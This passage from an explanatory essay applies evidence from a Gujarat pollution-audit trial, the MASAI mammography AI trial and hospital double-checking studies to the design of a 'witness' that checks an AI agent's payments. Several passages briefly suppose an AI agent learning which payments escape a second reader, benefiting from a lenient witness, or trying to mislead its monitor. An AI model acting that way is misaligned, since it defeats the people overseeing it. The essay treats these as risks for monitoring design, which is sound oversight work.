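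Another experiment in the same period tested more frequent visits by the board's own inspection teams. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a longer report on the project, gives preliminary results. Raising the average from 1.4 to 3.1 inspections a year more than doubled official citations but did not significantly increase closures or power cuts. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be chance. The estimate is too imprecise to show that inspections worked less well than the new audits, but it gives little support to the idea that more frequent inspections are enough.

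The board approved the main changes in 2012 and put them into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that helped fund the trial. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that has assigned auditors at random across the state since March 2015. It is less clear whether the benefits lasted, because the trial covered only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

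### From factories to AI vendors

When an AI company chooses and pays the firm that tests its agent, the arrangement closely resembles Gujarat's old audit system. Customers could instead pay into a common fund and have someone else assign the tester.

Re-checking is still applicable when the witness is a program that earns no fee. Rahman's theory of secret tests would have required the board to tell some factories to pollute more, so the researchers re-measured real pollution instead. A payments office can both run secret tests and re-check real payments. It can also re-check far more often than three times a year, because the agent makes thousands of payments. The longer report on the trial advises against relying on rare checks with enormous penalties, partly because it is easier to bribe a few re-checkers than many.

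Random assignment carries over less well to AI agents. Gujarat had dozens of separate auditing firms, but a company might run a hundred copies of one model. Assigning payments at random among those copies would achieve nothing, because they'd all tend to make the same mistakes.

The two settings may also differ in motive. A factory owner who bought a false report knew its purpose, while an AI agent that pays for 400 valves may have misread the invoice. The Gujarat results are therefore most relevant to agents or vendors that benefit from a lenient witness.

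In Gujarat, the board could estimate a plant's emissions by sending someone to take another sample, although pollution varies from day to day. A warehouse can recount the valves only until someone installs them, so the finance officer should choose which payments to re-check soon after the valves are delivered.

In each year of the trial, around 30% of plants avoided the witness altogether and submitted no audit report. The dirtiest plants in the old system were probably overrepresented among these. A payments office would have the same problem if it counted only the witness's reports and ignored payments that never reached the witness.

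### Sharing the reading of mammograms

In standard double reading, two radiologists examine each mammogram (breast X-ray). The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether an AI program could decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

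Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, at least one radiologist read every examination. The program assigned each examination to one or two radiologists, depending on the risk it found, and helped them spot possible cancers.

ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites earlier analyses of the trial, which found that radiologists did 44% less reading and that screening detected 29% more cancers. A 44% reduction implies that nearly nine in ten examinations went to a single radiologist.

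The main measure, interval cancers, took longer to collect. These are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last screening. They are the closest thing in screening to a known miss, though some may have been invisible or absent at the time of the screening.

| | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
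| Interval cancers | about 93 | about 82 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 262 | about 338 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Women without cancer recalled for more tests | 1.5% | 1.5% |

(The numbers of cancers follow from the published rates and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.)

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. But the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that screening with AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it passed that test narrowly. It may be better, but the trial doesn't establish that.

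The rise in the share of cancers found at screening, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is statistically significant but should be interpreted carefully. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light in the next two years without AI. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others may never have caused harm. The AI group did have fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer invasive ones (75 compared with 89), but Gommers and colleagues present these figures only as descriptive.

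### A witness that decides who looks

MASAI's arrangement is like a payments office where one person checks every payment and a program selects some for a colleague to check too. The trial suggests that this can save nearly half the work without a large rise in missed faults. It doesn't support the riskier arrangement, used in some coding products, in which a program approves most actions and no human sees them.

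The radiologists could see the program's output, so their readings weren't independent of it. As in Gujarat, the trial tested a combination of changes, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the images and how much from pointing out suspicious areas.

Unlike a tumor, which doesn't learn what shapes the program rates as harmless, a fraudster might learn which invoices get only one reader. An AI agent might learn this too if its training rewards it for avoiding scrutiny. A company that copies the design should therefore send some low-risk payments to a second reader at random.

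The same program sorted the images of all of the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group. If it underrates one kind of tumor, it will do so every time, but a radiologist still reads the image and may notice the tumor. There is less protection if the program that sorts the payments runs on the same model as the agent that proposes them, particularly if the human reader trusts the rating.

Screening errors are also easier to discover, because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, while a payment for sixty valves that never arrived may go unnoticed if the supplier says nothing. Even in MASAI, the main results appeared more than three years after the last women joined. A company that waited that long to judge an AI witness would probably have replaced the model several times.

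### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The nurses are supposed to check independently, each comparing the medicine with the prescription without telling the other what to expect. In a primed check, the first nurse gives the second some of the answer, for example by asking, "This is 5 ml of paracetamol, isn't it?"

In 2016, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues sent trained observers to nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney to watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. Apart from differences in timing, any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, so many of the errors were minor.

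| | Doses | Errors per 100 doses |
|---|---|---|
| Check required, done | 3,332 | 72 |
| Check required, missing or incomplete | 231 | 71 |
| Check optional, done | 416 | 29 |
| Check optional, missing or incomplete | 1,161 | 37 |

Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses, and explained in detail how to do one. Nurses did an independent check for only 36 of them, or 1%. Another 92.5% got a primed check.

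Required checks by a second nurse made no measurable difference to the error rate. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the true figure could be anything from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is still possible. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 133 hours of nursing a day across the hospital.

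Optional checks look more useful, with 29% lower odds of an error. Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask for one, perhaps because they were unsure about a dose. A second person may help more when the first has a question. But nurses who asked for a check were also less likely to be multitasking. The researchers adjusted for this, but other differences may remain.

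The study can't show whether independent checks work, because the observers saw only 43 of them, including seven among the optional checks. Experiments with planted errors have produced very different results. In a simulation that Westbrook and colleagues describe, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses who had to double-check found the errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs who didn't have to. ECRI's *Independent double checks* cites a 2001 study in which independent checks of medication carts and pharmacy orders caught 95% of planted errors. The nurses worked through a simulated emergency or intensive-care case, which may explain part of the gap. A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues, whose abstract IVTeam reproduces, found too little evidence to say that double-checking is better than single-checking. Only three of the studies it covered reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from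 primed ones.

### Why the second check becomes a signature

Nurses rarely check independently, partly because they lack time and partly because the checks are repetitive. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's wards, calls the second check "performative at best". The hospital required two signatures, and a primed check was the quickest way to get them. One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process when the dose hadn't changed for three shifts.

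*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse check the prepared dose against the original order before reviewing the first nurse's work. For the valves, the witness would read the delivery record and write down the quantity before seeing the agent's figure. Software can enforce this sequence every time, which is hard for a hospital to do with two busy people. The check would also take seconds instead of minutes.

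Two copies of one model are still less independent than two nurses, because the copies share blind spots. Nurses' errors are also honest mistakes, so the hospital studies provide little evidence about an agent that tries to mislead its witness.

In Sydney, the researchers learned the error rate only because observers stood beside the nurses and wrote down what they did. The hospital's records might have shown two signatures for a dose and no error. Random re-checks can give a company similar evidence, as long as the person doing them doesn't see the agent's or the witness's answers.

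### When each checker relies on the others

A second checker may also make the first one less careful. In a 2004 paper on protecting nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards can make a site less secure. Guards may relax because they expect someone else to notice an intruder, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. Each new guard is also another person who might help a thief.

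The first effect does less harm when the checks are independent. The payment witness misses 20% of faults. Two independent witnesses that each miss 20% would together miss only 4%. Even if carelessness raised each one's miss rate to almost 45%, the pair would still do no worse than one careful witness. But if the second witness only confirms what the first one says, the pair misses everything the first one misses, so adding the second does more harm than good if it makes the first even slightly less careful.

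Sagan's argument might help explain the hospital results. Error rates were almost the same with and without a required check. The second nurse may have caught very few errors, or may have caught some while the first nurse prepared doses less carefully, knowing that a check would follow. Westbrook and colleagues measured errors in the doses patients received, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

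In MASAI, radiologists may have looked harder at an image because they knew nobody else would read it, or they may have relaxed because they knew the program had rated it low-risk. The overall results were good, so any harm from relaxing evidently didn't outweigh the program's benefits.

A model with fixed weights doesn't become less careful because someone else is also checking the work, though it might respond to an instruction that mentions a later review. The finance officer is more likely to do so. Suppose the officer catches 54% of faults when working alone, like the people who judged Magentic-UI's answers. Even if the officer then relies completely on the witness and stops looking at payments it has passed, the office can catch more faults than it would without a witness, up to 80%, provided the officer checks every flagged payment properly.

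The company might then rely on the officer too. It might switch to a cheaper witness that misses half of all faults, assuming that a human reads everything anyway. The office would then catch at most 50% of faults, less than the officer caught alone, even though every payment still has two approvals.

Gujarat's new system made this kind of reliance less attractive by scoring each auditor's readings separately. A company can do the same by recording the officer's and the witness's verdicts on planted faults before either sees the other's. Allowing witnesses only to report also limits the risk Sagan saw in each additional guard.
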